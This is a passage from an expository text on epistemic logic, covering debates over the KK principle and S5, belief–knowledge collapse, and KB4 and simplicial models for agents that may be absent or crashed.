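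Each further "he knows that" uses up another inch, so one can put it in front of "the tree is not 0 inches tall" 99 times, but not 100. Dutant finds this hard to accept, since nothing seems to change between one level and the next, and even an ideal agent could not escape the limit if its knowledge were inexact. Williamson accepts the consequence in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*. The agents in these models already draw every possible conclusion, so better reasoning would not help them, and satisfying KK is not "a booby prize for those who are bad at logic".

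Some critics deny that knowledge has to be safe from error. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery and would have poisoned the water if she had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although it was nearly poisoned. But Dutant points out that Williamson needs only a margin for error in cases like Magoo's, not a general principle of safety. Without that margin, Magoo could know by looking that a 99-inch tree was not 100 inches tall.

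Joseph Halpern's reply seems better to me to meet the argument on its own ground, because it keeps Magoo's eyesight as poor as before.

 

In Halpern's model, a world fixes both the height of the tree and Magoo's estimate of it, and arrows connect any two worlds where his estimate is the same. If he estimates 101 inches, he can access worlds where the tree is 100, 101 or 102 inches tall. Having the same estimate is an equivalence relation, so all of S5 holds, including KK, but Magoo never knows the exact height.

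Williamson's margin for error fails because when the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 101, he knows that it is not 99. A different margin holds instead: if he *estimates* i + 1 inches, he does not know that the tree is not i inches tall. From knowing that he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, he can now infer something about his estimate but nothing new about the tree, so the argument cannot continue past its first round.

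Halpern's model assumes that Magoo is never wrong about his own estimate. Dutant drops this assumption by adding Magoo's estimate of his estimate, which may also be slightly off, and KK can then fail again. On this view, whether KK holds depends on how well agents can detect their own states, and inexact eyesight alone does not make it fail.

Williamson grants that richer models can avoid the failure of KK, but he doubts that they do so for good reasons. He considers an observer looking from a distance at an unmarked clock with one hand. Worlds in his frames may differ in the position of the hand and in any other respect, including the observer's powers of discrimination. He derives failures of KK from general conditions on these frames, chiefly that they look the same however one rotates the clock.

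Other defenders of KK start from a different account of knowledge. *Logic 2* describes a theory in which a belief state amounts to knowledge of p if conditions are normal and, under normal conditions, being in that state implies p. What holds under normal conditions does not vary from world to world. So under normal conditions, being in the state also implies that the state amounts to knowledge of p, and KK follows.

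### Knowing everything that follows

In his argument, Williamson assumes that Magoo draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows. All possible-worlds models have this feature, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. In such a model, someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory also knows all its theorems, including those that nobody has proved.

Even if we require only that agents know the *obvious* consequences of everything they know, they must still know the theorem at the end of a long proof. The proof is a chain of obvious steps, and they would know each step in turn, as an exercise in the lecture notes brings out.

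Hintikka first responded by changing the terminology. He proposed that if someone knows the axioms but denies a remote theorem, we should call the denial "indefensible" rather than call the person inconsistent. Critics answered that the fault lay in the person's limited reasoning, not in the proposition. In the 1970s Hintikka turned to "impossible possible worlds", in which contradictions can be true. An agent may fail to rule these worlds out. They block the unwanted inferences but can also block the wanted ones, so one has to add conditions to recover any laws of knowledge.

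Closure under consequence is harmless if K stands for *implicit* knowledge or for the knowledge of an ideal reasoner, but we then learn less about actual people from the logic. Another response is awareness logic, in which knowledge of a formula is explicit only if the agent is also aware of that formula.

But reading K as implicit knowledge does not answer the objections to axioms 4 and 5. Bob could draw every conclusion that follows from what he knows and still not discover that Ann had lied. Magoo's problem comes from his poor eyesight, which more reasoning would not correct.

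### How belief collapses into knowledge

Since S5 describes knowledge and KD45 describes belief, one might simply put both in one model, with two relations for each agent. Something then has to connect them. Two principles look plausible:

- K_a φ → B_a φ: what one knows, one also believes.
- B_a φ → B_a K_a φ: what one believes, one believes that one knows.

In 1978, Wolfgang Lenzen introduced the principle that believing something implies believing that one knows it. The principle fits belief in the sense of conviction, which leaves no room for doubt, but not the belief of someone who says "I believe the shop is open, but I don't know".

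Together with S5 and KD45, these principles make belief and knowledge the same thing. Suppose that a believes φ without knowing it:

1. B_a φ and ¬K_a φ, by assumption.
2. B_a K_a φ, because a believes φ and so believes that a knows it.
3. K_a ¬K_a φ, from ¬K_a φ by axiom 5.
4. B_a ¬K_a φ, from step 3, because a believes what a knows.
5. B_a ⊥, from steps 2 and 4.

Step 5 contradicts axiom D, so B_a φ implies K_a φ. The converse also holds, so the two are equivalent. No belief is then false, and Bob cannot believe Ann's lie.

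Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this result in 1986. The proof uses axiom 5 for knowledge, axiom D for belief and the two connecting principles. Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of these four prevents the collapse.

Even without the principle about conviction, a smaller problem remains. Steps 3 to 5 still show that B_a K_a φ implies K_a φ, as Frans Voorbraak pointed out in 1993. Nobody can then make Bob's mistake of believing that they know something when they don't.

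### Ways out

*Dropping axiom D* has little to recommend it. Anyone who believed something without knowing it would believe a contradiction, and therefore everything.

In 1996, Halpern proposed *restricting "knowledge implies belief"* to formulas without K or B. Step 4 then fails, because ¬K_a φ contains K. But if the other principles stay, Bob knows that he does not know the coin shows tails, yet believes that he does know it.

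One can keep both S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief by dropping the principle that believing something implies believing one knows it. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, study this combination and also assume that agents know what they believe (B_a φ → K_a B_a φ). They prove that every KD45 frame can be extended in exactly one way to a frame for both knowledge and belief. In that extension, two worlds belong to the same cell of the agent's knowledge partition if some world is compatible with the agent's beliefs at both.

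Bob's belief arrows lead from both H and T to T, so H and T belong to the same cell for knowledge. He believes that the coin shows tails, but he does not know it, and he knows that he does not. He would not know it even if Ann had told the truth, because he would have had the same beliefs if she had lied. S5 knowledge is therefore very hard to attain.

Although the belief arrows determine the knowledge arrows, no formula built from B alone defines K. Halpern and colleagues prove this with three worlds. Belief arrows lead from world 1 to itself, and from worlds 2 and 3 to world 2. All basic facts are true at 1 and 2 and false at 3. The cells for knowledge are {1} and {2, 3}, so the agent knows a basic fact p at 1 but not at 2. Yet every formula about beliefs and basic facts has the same truth value at 1 and 2.

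*Dropping axiom 5 for knowledge* is what most of the philosophers in this debate prefer. They disagree about how much of it to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these proposals, from weakest to strongest:

| Logic of knowledge | Added to K, T and 4 | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | nothing | Hintikka (closest match) |
| S4.2 | ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ | Lenzen |
| S4.3 | of any two worlds accessible from the same world, one is accessible from the other | van der Hoek |
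| S4.4 | (φ ∧ ¬Kφ) → K¬Kφ | von Kutschera |
| S5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | Fagin and colleagues, among many others |

### Stalnaker's combined logic

Robert Stalnaker arrived at S4.2 by asking how knowledge and belief are related. Stalnaker, in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, surveys the formal relations between the two. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* sets out his system and proves its main properties. Knowledge satisfies S4, and five principles connect it with belief:

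- Bφ → ¬B¬φ: beliefs are consistent.
- Kφ → Bφ: what one knows, one believes.
- Bφ → KBφ: one knows what one believes.
- ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ: one knows what one does not believe.
- Bφ → BKφ: what one believes, one believes that one knows.

An agent therefore has perfect knowledge of its own beliefs, but not of its own knowledge, since knowledge also depends on the facts.

Belief can now be defined in terms of knowledge, since Bφ is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ. An agent believes φ exactly when it cannot rule out that it knows φ. Suppose first that Bφ holds. Then BKφ holds, and so does ¬B¬Kφ, by consistency. Since the agent believes whatever it knows, ¬K¬Kφ follows. Conversely, suppose ¬Bφ holds. The agent knows that it does not believe φ, and it knows that knowledge requires belief. It therefore knows that it does not know φ, so ¬K¬Kφ is false.

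If we replace B by ¬K¬K in the consistency principle, we get ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, the axiom that turns S4 into S4.2. The whole system yields exactly the KD45 laws of belief, although Stalnaker directly assumes only one of them, consistency.

The barn example shows how the system works. Let p mean that the woman is looking at a barn, and take three worlds:

- In *Good*, she is looking at a real barn, and there are no fakes in the valley.
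- In *Lucky*, she is looking at the only real barn among fakes.
- In *Fake*, she is looking at a fake barn.

She can access only Good from Good, but all three worlds from Lucky and Fake. She knows p only at Good but believes it at all three worlds, because she can never rule out being in Good, where she would know it. Her belief is knowledge at Good, true but not knowledge at Lucky, and false at Fake. At Lucky and Fake she does not know p and does not know that she does not know it, so axiom 5 fails, as it should. The axiom of S4.4 also fails at Lucky.

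Halpern and colleagues object to all the logics up to S4.4 because every law of these logics holds if one defines knowledge as true belief, with KD45 for belief. The laws therefore do not capture what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. This objection to the axioms is fair, but it does not show that they equate knowledge with true belief. The two can differ in Stalnaker's system, as they do at Lucky.

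*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) criticizes Stalnaker's principles on other grounds. It argues that their plausibility depends on reading K sometimes as what the agent knows and sometimes as what the agent could come to know. It uses topology to separate the two readings.

Stalnaker accepted positive introspection (axiom 4) only provisionally. Without it, his five principles connecting knowledge and belief still yield KD45 as the logic of belief, so someone persuaded by Williamson to reject the axiom can use them too. But if one instead defines belief as ¬K¬K and assumes only K, T and the S4.2 axiom for knowledge, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q".

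### Why computer scientists and economists keep S5

Lomuscio and colleagues acknowledge the philosophical criticism of S5 and explain why it does not trouble computer scientists and economists, who use "knowledge" to mean the information available to an agent. In a computer network, each process has a *local state*, which includes the values of its variables and its record of past messages. A *global state* consists of all the local states and the state of the environment. A process knows φ if φ is true in every possible global state in which its local state is the same.

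A process cannot distinguish global states in which its local state is the same. This makes accessibility an equivalence relation, as with the two processors that read different variables, so S5 follows. If a process's local state does not guarantee φ, then it does not guarantee φ in any global state that the process cannot distinguish from the actual one, which is all axiom 5 requires. The axiom also suits the assumption in economics and game theory that players reason about their own information as thoroughly as is logically possible.

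On this reading, Bob's case is no longer a counterexample. His local state is that he has heard Ann say "tails". If she might be lying, that state is compatible with both heads and tails, so he does not know which side is up, and his information does not imply that he knows. He falsely believes that he knows, and the model needs a separate relation to represent that belief.

What an agent knows depends on which global states the modeller includes. If the model contains no state in which Ann lies, Bob knows that the coin shows tails when he hears her say "tails". Similarly, a process that reads a sensor knows the temperature only if the model contains no state in which the sensor is faulty. If the model includes such states, the process knows the sensor's reading but not the temperature.

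## Where does the standard framework assume that every agent is aware of every other?

A process knows the temperature if the modeller leaves out worlds with faulty sensors. Likewise, the other agents know that Bob is there if the modeller leaves out every world in which he is missing. The modeller can choose whether to include faulty sensors, but S5 and KD45 exclude worlds without Bob. The language has one operator for each agent on a fixed list, and axioms T and D each require every agent on the list to have at least one arrow from every world. By necessitation, everyone then knows that every agent has such an arrow.

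### From an axiom to common knowledge

Axiom D for Bob is ¬B_b ⊥, "Bob does not believe a contradiction". It is true at a world exactly if Bob has an arrow from there, because an agent with no accessible worlds believes everything. Since it is an axiom, one can apply necessitation to it as often as one likes:

1. ¬B_b ⊥, by axiom D.
2. B_a ¬B_b ⊥, from step 1 by necessitation for Ann.
3. B_b B_a ¬B_b ⊥, from step 2 by necessitation for Bob.

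The same steps work for any agents in any order. So everyone believes ¬B_b ⊥, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on, which makes it common belief (defined like common knowledge, with B in place of K). In S5 the derivation starts from axiom T, one instance of which is K_b ⊥ → ⊥, or equivalently ¬K_b ⊥.

Any other axiom becomes common knowledge in the same way. One example is a central librarian who knows everything the other agents know. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi (2011), in *Reasoning about local properties in modal logic*, point out that if K_a φ → K_b φ is an axiom, it is common knowledge that b knows at least as much as a, and no event can ever leave agent a knowing something that b does not. Balbiani, van der Hoek and Kuijer (2023), in *Simple Axioms for Local Properties*, likewise point out that if axiom T guarantees that an agent's knowledge is truthful, its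 truthfulness has to be common knowledge.

Both papers look for ways to state such properties at one world without imposing them on all the others. Stating reflexivity or transitivity this way takes a new symbol, because no ordinary formula is true at exactly the worlds where the property holds. But as Balbiani and colleagues note, the existing language can already express that Bob has an arrow from a world, for example with ¬B_b ⊥. A logician who wants Bob to have arrows from some worlds and not from others therefore only needs to stop treating ¬B_b ⊥ as an axiom or, for knowledge, to replace S5 with KB4.

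Connecting arrows with presence takes a further step, and *A Simplicial Model for KB4_n* (Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum, 2021) takes it by defining "a is dead" as K_a ⊥. This makes good sense for knowledge, because Bob's arrows from a world lead to the worlds he cannot tell apart from it, given the information he has there. If he is not there, he has no information there, and so no arrows. On this reading, S5 makes it common knowledge that every agent on the list is present.

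B_b ⊥ can mean either that Bob is absent or that his beliefs are contradictory, since he has no accessible worlds in either case. K_b ⊥ does not have the second reading, because nobody can know a contradiction. Axiom D requires beliefs to be consistent, and guarantees that agents are present only as a side effect.

### Four assumptions in one

Presence is only part of what the framework takes for granted about Bob. S5 combines at least four assumptions:

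| Assumption | What in the framework produces it | A theorem that reflects it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows that b is present | b has an arrow from every world | K_a ¬K_b ⊥ |
| Everyone knows who b is | the name b stands for the same agent at every world | none, since the language cannot say who someone is |
| Everyone has the concept of b | K_a applies to every formula, including those that mention b | K_a(K_b p ∨ ¬K_b p) |
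| Everyone knows that b reasons by the same axioms | necessitation applies to the axioms for b | K_a(K_b p → K_b K_b p) |

Critics of the framework have not all focused on the same part of it. In *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems*, Singh and Khemani (2020) observe that models of belief usually represent beliefs about the world but not about which agents are present. They trace the implicit assumption that all agents know of one another to the practice of defining an accessibility relation for each agent at each state.

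That practice does not by itself assume that every agent is aware of every other, because the definition of a model allows Bob's relation to contain no pair that begins at w. Singh and Khemani, for example, use a three-world model in which one agent's relation consists of a single loop at one world. The framework makes the assumption only when it adds D or T, which rule out such relations.

According to Goubault and colleagues, the standard framework makes this assumption by having the same n agents take part in every possible world, which they call a "core assumption" of their earlier work on S5. They represent each agent's local state as a point and each world as the shape that joins its agents' points. With three agents, every world of an S5 model is then a triangle. If one of the three has crashed, only two points remain, and the world should be an edge.

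Wang and Seligman (2018), in *When Names Are Not Commonly Known*, object to the second row of the table. In standard epistemic logic, a name refers to the same agent at every world, so it is common knowledge whom each name refers to. Wang and Seligman let a name refer to different agents at different worlds, but they keep presence fixed, since each of their models has one set of agents for all its worlds. Every name refers to one of these agents at every world, and axiom T still holds for names. So ¬K_b ⊥ remains a theorem, and Ann knows that there is an agent called b even if she doesn't know which agent that is.

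Conversely, a process in a network may know which machine b is, and have its address, without knowing whether b is still running.

The third assumption holds even if we give up the first. K_b p ∨ ¬K_b p is a law of propositional logic, so necessitation yields K_a(K_b p ∨ ¬K_b p) even in a system whose only modal axiom is K. Removing T and D allows Ann to doubt that Bob is present, but every thought about him that the language can express is still available to her.

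Fourth, Bob might be present and well known to everyone but slow to reason. Fagin and colleagues show how much the muddy children puzzle depends on ruling this out. If Bob truthfully says no the first time the father asks, Alice can use his answer to say yes the second time only if she knows he is being truthful. Each child must also know that the others can see, heard the father and can do the reasoning. The usual solution with k muddy children requires k − 1 levels of such knowledge, and most people who hear the story assume that all of it is common knowledge.

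### Unsure, sure of the opposite, or unaware

Suppose that Bob is in the next room. Ann may fail to know this for different reasons:

- She is *unsure* whether he is there. Some of the worlds she considers possible contain him and others do not, so both K_a ¬K_b ⊥ and K_a K_b ⊥ are false.
- She is *sure that he is absent*. He is missing from every world she considers possible, so B_a B_b ⊥ is true.
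- She is *unaware* of him. She has never heard of Bob, and the question of whether he is there has never come up for her.

If someone asked her whether Bob was next door, she would answer "I don't know" in the first case, "No" in the second and "Who?" in the third.

In S5, Ann cannot doubt that Bob is present, because K_a ¬K_b ⊥ is a theorem and K_b ⊥ is true only if Bob is absent. KD45 lets Ann have false beliefs about almost anything else, but she cannot falsely believe that Bob is absent. B_a ¬B_b ⊥ is a theorem, so if B_a B_b ⊥ were also true, Ann would believe a contradiction. Unawareness is harder to accommodate, since no formula of the language expresses it. It cannot be defined as not knowing whether Bob is present, because by negative introspection Ann would then know that she does not know this, and someone who has never heard of Bob has no such thought.

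Singh and Khemani separate two levels of ignorance along these lines. At the first level, an agent is uncertain whether something is true but certain that there is something to know. The second concerns "existence itself", and they leave it aside. Their own example shows how easily the two can be confused. They describe one agent as oblivious of another's presence, but in their model this agent *believes* that the other is absent. To hold that false belief, the agent must have some idea of whom it is about.

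A separate literature deals with unawareness itself. *Action models for knowledge and awareness*, by Van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada, distinguishes being uncertain about a proposition from being unaware of it. It also distinguishes becoming aware of a proposition from learning whether it is true. In *Semantics for Knowledge and Change of Awareness* (2014), an agent can also become aware of other agents, or of herself.

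The word "aware" also has a weaker use. Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, treat awareness of an agent as a kind of knowledge. Their models specify which agents are present at which worlds, and an agent's equivalence relation covers only the worlds where that agent is present. In one of their two senses, Ann is aware of Bob if he is present in every world she cannot tell apart from the actual one. She need not know much about him. In their example, a woman who sees a parked, unmarked police car is aware of the car, though she does not know that it is a police car.

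Ann is unaware of Bob in this sense even if she is only unsure whether he is present. S5 requires every agent to be present at every world, so Bob is present in all the worlds Ann cannot tell apart, whatever she can see. Every agent is therefore aware of every other, however little they know about one another.

### Why logicians made the assumption

The question of which agents were present seldom arose in the applications that shaped modern epistemic logic. The designer of a network often knows how many processes it has, and the rules of a game specify the players. Fagin and colleagues number their agents from 1 to n and allow wires and message buffers to count as agents. Someone analysing a circuit has little reason to model one wire as uncertain whether another exists.

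A fixed list of agents also keeps the language simple. With one operator per agent, the language needs no variables or quantifiers, and the decidability results in the earlier sections apply. One alternative, term-modal logic, lets a variable replace the agent's name on the operator, so that one can write "everyone who is present knows p". Wang and Seligman report that this logic is undecidable, and that even its propositional fragment is undecidable.

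The group operators also depend on the list. If the members of G differed from world to world, no single conjunction could express "everyone in G knows φ" at every world.

Finally, leaving presence out makes models smaller. Fagin and colleagues observe that if it is common knowledge that all the muddy children can see, there is no point in recording it, because it is true at every world. They distinguish two senses of common knowledge. A formula is common knowledge in the technical sense if it is true at every reachable world. A fact is common knowledge in the informal sense if it holds throughout the model, although the language may have no formula for it, as with the fact that no child is blind. The agents' presence is usually common knowledge in the informal sense, and if we read ¬K_b ⊥ as "b is present", it is also common knowledge in the technical sense.

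The two facts differ in how easily a modeller can undo the simplification. To allow for a blind child, the modeller adds worlds in which the child is blind and gives the child larger cells there, since a blind child can rule out fewer possibilities. The result is still an S5 model. To allow for an absent child, the modeller would add worlds from which the child has no arrows, and the model would no longer be S5.

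### A child who may be a doll

Suppose Ann and Bob are the two muddy children in the puzzle, and their father has just announced that at least one of them is muddy. In this version, each child stays silent until they know the answer to his repeated question. Ann can see the mud on Bob's forehead, but he is sitting so still that she cannot rule out that he is a lifelike doll. Bob has no such doubt about Ann.

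Before the first question, Ann considers four worlds possible. Bob's forehead is muddy in all of them, so the father's statement is true in all of them:

| World | Ann's forehead | Bob | Does Bob speak up at the first question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | muddy | child | no |
| 2 | muddy | doll | no |
| 3 | clean | child | yes |
| 4 | clean | doll | no |

In world 3, Bob sees a clean forehead, concludes that his own is muddy and speaks up. In world 1, he sees a muddy forehead and cannot tell whether his own is muddy. In worlds 2 and 4, he is a doll and never says anything.

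Bob's silence rules out world 3, which leaves Ann with worlds 1, 2 and 4. Her forehead is clean in world 4, so she still does not know that it is muddy, and she stays silent again at the second question.

If she had been certain that Bob was a child, she would have started with only worlds 1 and 3. His silence would have ruled out world 3, and she would have known at once that she was muddy. Bob is a child in both versions and behaves the same way at the first question, so only Ann's doubt about him changes what she can learn about her own forehead.

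Ann's doubt delays her answer by one round. Bob reasons that if his forehead were clean, Ann would have seen this and spoken up at the first question. She did not, so he speaks up at the second. Dolls do not talk, so his answer rules out worlds 2 and 4, and Ann can answer at the third question. In the ordinary puzzle, both children answer at the second.

### Does the list belong only to the modeller?

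One can object that the list of agents is part of the modeller's notation and that the agents in the model need not be aware of it. Fagin and colleagues describe their notion of knowledge as external, meaning that the designer of a system ascribes it to the system's parts. An agent does not have to compute what it knows or answer questions about it. On this view, K_a ¬K_b ⊥ means that Bob has an arrow from every world compatible with Ann's information, and this does not require Ann to have any thought about Bob.

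This is a good answer to part of the worry. If K_a φ means only that Ann's information implies φ, she can know in this sense that Bob either knows p or does not, even if she has no concept of Bob. The third row of the table is then no more troubling than the claim that she knows every theorem of arithmetic that follows from axioms she knows.

The external reading does not solve the problem of presence. On that reading, K_a ¬K_b ⊥ still means that Ann's information implies that Bob is there, and in the doll story it does not. An observer with exactly her information and unlimited powers of reasoning could not tell a motionless child from a good doll. A model without worlds 2 and 4 therefore misdescribes her information, whoever listed the worlds. The mistake also affects formulas that do not mention Bob. After Bob's first silence, "Ann knows that Ann is muddy" is true in the two-world model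 and false in the four-world model.

### Adding "Bob is present" to S5

A simple repair leaves S5 as it is and adds a basic fact here_b, "Bob is present", that is true at some worlds and false at others. In the doll story, here_b is true at worlds 1 and 3 and false at worlds 2 and 4. Goubault and colleagues describe an older approach of this kind by Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses, who studied networks in which processes may crash. Dwork and Moses kept the crashed processes in the model as ordinary S5 agents and gave them a special local state called "fail".

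The repair can express Ann's doubt as ¬K_a here_b ∧ ¬K_a ¬here_b. It can also express that Bob knows about her doubt, that his presence is common knowledge, or, in KD45, that Ann believes he is absent (B_a ¬here_b). It also handles the puzzle correctly. Let m_b mean that Bob is muddy. Bob speaks up if he is present and knows that he is muddy, so Ann learns from his silence that ¬(here_b ∧ K_b m_b) was true. This formula is false at only one of her four worlds, world 3.

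Unawareness remains out of reach, because here_b is one more formula that K_a applies to. But the stranger consequences concern Bob himself. At world 4 he is a doll, and S5 still requires him to have a cell there, which contains at least world 4. There are two possibilities:

- Every world in the cell is one where Bob is a doll. Then K_b ¬here_b is true at world 4, and the doll knows that it is a doll.
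- The cell also contains a world where Bob is a child. Then at that world K_b here_b is false, and a real child cannot tell that he is not a doll.

In any S5 model where Bob is sometimes absent, either an absent Bob knows that he is absent or a present Bob does not know that he is present. The "fail" state is an example of the first possibility. A crashed process is in the same local state in every world where it has crashed, so it knows that it has crashed. It also knows every theorem, and whenever it does not know something, it knows that it does not, so the repair in effect treats an absent agent as a present one with very little information.

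Even if nobody asks what the doll knows, its knowledge affects whether everyone in the group knows something. If the doll has no information about foreheads, then at world 4 it is false that everyone knows that Bob is muddy, although Ann, the only child there, can see that he is. Dwork and Moses had to introduce new operators for knowledge and common knowledge that depend on which processes are still running.

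A modeller can also disregard the doll's knowledge by never using K_b without here_b. One of two ways to do this is to define "Bob knows φ" as here_b ∧ K_b φ. Bob then knows nothing when he is absent, not even p ∨ ¬p. Necessitation fails under this definition, because Bob does not know valid formulas at worlds where he is absent.

If "Bob knows φ" stands for here_b → K_b φ instead, necessitation holds, but Bob knows everything, including ⊥, in worlds where he is absent. If Bob always knows he is present when he is, this reading gives the same results as deleting his arrows to and from the worlds where he is absent. The remaining relation is symmetric and transitive but not reflexive, and "Bob knows ⊥" is true exactly where he is absent, as in Goubault and colleagues' definition of a dead agent.

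## What logic results if an agent may be absent from some worlds?

Once we delete an absent agent's arrows, the relation that remains is called a *partial equivalence relation*, because it is an equivalence relation on some of the worlds and empty on the rest. If agent a has an arrow from w to a world v, then by symmetry there is one from v to w, and by transitivity one from w to itself. So if w has no loop for a, none of a's arrows enter or leave it.

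Agent a is therefore present in w exactly when R_a links w to itself. We then call a *alive* in w, and otherwise *dead*. The terms come from work on processes that crash, but here "dead" covers every kind of absence, including that of a doll that was never a child. Since K_a ⊥ is true exactly where a is dead, we can write dead(a) for K_a ⊥ and alive(a) for ¬K_a ⊥.

### The axioms of KB4

KB4 consists of the laws of propositional logic, modus ponens, necessitation and the axioms K, B (φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ) and 4 (K_a φ → K_a K_a φ). It is sound and complete for models in which every agent's relation is a partial equivalence relation. KB4 lacks axiom T but still has negative introspection (axiom 5), which follows from B and 4. If ¬K_a φ, then K_a ¬K_a K_a φ by B. By 4, ¬K_a K_a φ implies ¬K_a φ, so K_a ¬K_a φ.

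*Living agents know that they are alive.* Substituting ⊥ for φ in axiom 5 gives ¬K_a ⊥ → K_a ¬K_a ⊥, which is alive(a) → K_a alive(a).

*What living agents know is true.* Suppose that K_a φ is true and φ is false.

1. K_a ¬K_a φ, from ¬φ by axiom B.
2. K_a K_a φ, from K_a φ by axiom 4.
3. K_a ⊥, from steps 1 and 2.

So a is dead. A living agent therefore satisfies axiom T.

If agent a is dead, K_a ⊥ holds, so a "knows" every formula φ. The formula ⊥ → φ is a law of propositional logic, so K_a(⊥ → φ) is a theorem by necessitation. By axiom K, K_a ⊥ then implies K_a φ.

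K_b φ is automatically true at worlds where b is not alive, so K_a K_b φ is equivalent to K_a(alive(b) → K_b φ). To check whether a knows that b knows φ, one only has to consider the worlds where b is alive.

If we add alive(a) as an axiom for every agent, we get S5 back. Without that axiom, necessitation doesn't make anybody's presence common knowledge. Everyone still knows that *if* Bob is present, he knows that he is, and whatever he knows is true. KB4 also removes the dilemma that S5 created about what the doll knows, because Bob has no arrows at the worlds where he is a doll, and he knows that he is present wherever he is a child.

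### Worlds as triangles, edges and points

Goubault and colleagues came to KB4 from geometry. A *simplicial complex* is a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, glued along shared parts. In their models, each corner of the shape is one agent's local state, coloured to show whose it is, and a world joins the corners of the agents present in it. A world with three agents is a triangle, a world with two is an edge, and a world with one is a point. If an agent is in the same local state in two worlds, those worlds share that agent's corner and the agent cannot tell them apart.

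In the coin model from the beginning, for example, Ann has one corner for having seen heads and another for having seen tails. Bob, who has seen neither, has one corner. World H is the edge between Ann's "heads" corner and Bob's corner, and T is the edge between her "tails" corner and Bob's. The two edges meet at Bob's corner because he cannot tell H from T.

K_a φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that shares a's corner with it. In models of S5, every world has a corner for every agent, and topologists call such a complex *pure*. The complexes for KB4 may be *impure*, with different numbers of corners in different worlds.

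Computer scientists have used these shapes since 1993 to prove that some tasks are impossible for a network. In one such task, *k-set agreement*, the processes must settle on at most k different values. A procedure for solving a task turns each final local state into an output, so it amounts to a map from one complex to another that preserves colours and keeps the corners of each world together. Goubault and colleagues prove that agents cannot gain knowledge along such a map. If a suitable formula is true at a world of the second complex, it is also true at every world of the first that the map sends there. One can therefore rule out such a map by finding a suitable formula that is true throughout the second complex but false somewhere in the first.

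### Three processes and one round of messages

The main example has three processes, a, b and c, with inputs 1, 2 and 3. Each process sends its input to the other two. A process may crash before it finishes sending, and then at most one of its messages arrives. A global clock marks the end of the round, and a message that has not arrived by then never will. A process is alive at the end if it sent all its messages. Its local state is the set containing its own input and any inputs it has received.

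Process a can end up with {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3}, and the other two also have four possible local states each, so the complex has 12 corners. It has 13 worlds:

- one triangle, where nobody crashed;
- nine edges, where one process crashed. There are three for each process, because it may have reached either of the others or neither;
- three isolated points, where two processes crashed and the survivor heard from nobody.

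Five of these worlds are enough to show how the model works:

| World | What happened | a has | b has | c has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | nobody crashed | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| w2 | b crashed after reaching only a | 1, 2, 3 | dead | 1, 3 |
| w3 | c crashed after reaching only a | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | dead |
| w4 | c crashed before reaching anyone | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | dead |
| w5 | c crashed after reaching only b | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | dead |

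At w1, process a does not know whether process c is alive. Process a has all three inputs in w1, w2 and w3, so it cannot tell these worlds apart. Process c is alive in w1 and w2, but in w3 it crashed after sending its message to a and before sending its message to b. Both K_a alive(c) and K_a dead(c) are therefore false at w1.

At w4, a and b both know that c is dead. Process a considers w4 and w5 possible, b considers w3 and w4 possible, and c is dead in all three. Neither a nor b has received c's message, and once the clock marks the end of the round, only a crash can explain that.

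But at w4, a does not know that b knows. In w5, which a cannot rule out, b received c's message and so considers w1 possible, where c is alive.

The model must also specify which facts about a dead process are true. Goubault and colleagues keep "c's input is 3" true at w3 and w5, where c told someone its input before it crashed. They make it false at w4, where a and b are in the same position as if c had never run. So at w1, a knows all three inputs, but it does not know that b knows c's input, because a cannot rule out w3, where b never received that input and cannot rule out w4.

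### A lone survivor who knows everything

The 13 worlds do not cover every possible run. Suppose b and c each send their input to a and then crash before sending it to each other. Process a is the only survivor, and it has all three inputs. The corner for a with {1, 2, 3} is already part of w1, w2 and w3, and in these models a shape counts as a world only if it is not part of a larger one. This run therefore has no world of its own, so a knows at w1 that at least one of the others is alive, although nothing it has received guarantees this.

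Two principles hold in all the simplicial models of this kind but are not provable in KB4:

- In every world, at least one agent is alive.
- If a is alive and everybody else is dead, then φ → K_a φ. A lone survivor knows everything that is true.

The first principle matters little, since one could add an empty world. The second holds because a world with only one agent is an isolated point that shares its one corner with no other world, so that agent considers no other world possible. This second principle is easy to overlook, and the first published version of the 2021 paper omitted it.

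It also rules out the doll story. In the world where Ann is muddy and Bob is a doll, Ann is the only agent present. The second principle implies that she knows she is muddy and knows Bob is a doll, but in the story she knows neither. KB4 itself allows the story, so the conflict comes from the geometry.

*Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the restriction with more general models, in which the modeller chooses which parts of a larger shape also count as worlds. A corner of a triangle can then be a world in which two agents have died without the third noticing. In one example, processes can crash only before the start, and the model has 25 worlds: 3 points, 9 edges and 13 triangles. A process that hears from nobody in this example cannot tell whether it is alone.

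This still does not fully cover Ann's case. The doll story has two worlds in which only she is present, muddy in one and clean in the other. Her local state is the same in both, so the two worlds would have to be the same point. The models in *Semi-simplicial Set Models for Distributed Knowledge* (2023), by Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues, are more general. According to their paper on faulty agents, these models allow several copies of a world with the same corners.

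### Has anyone proved completeness?

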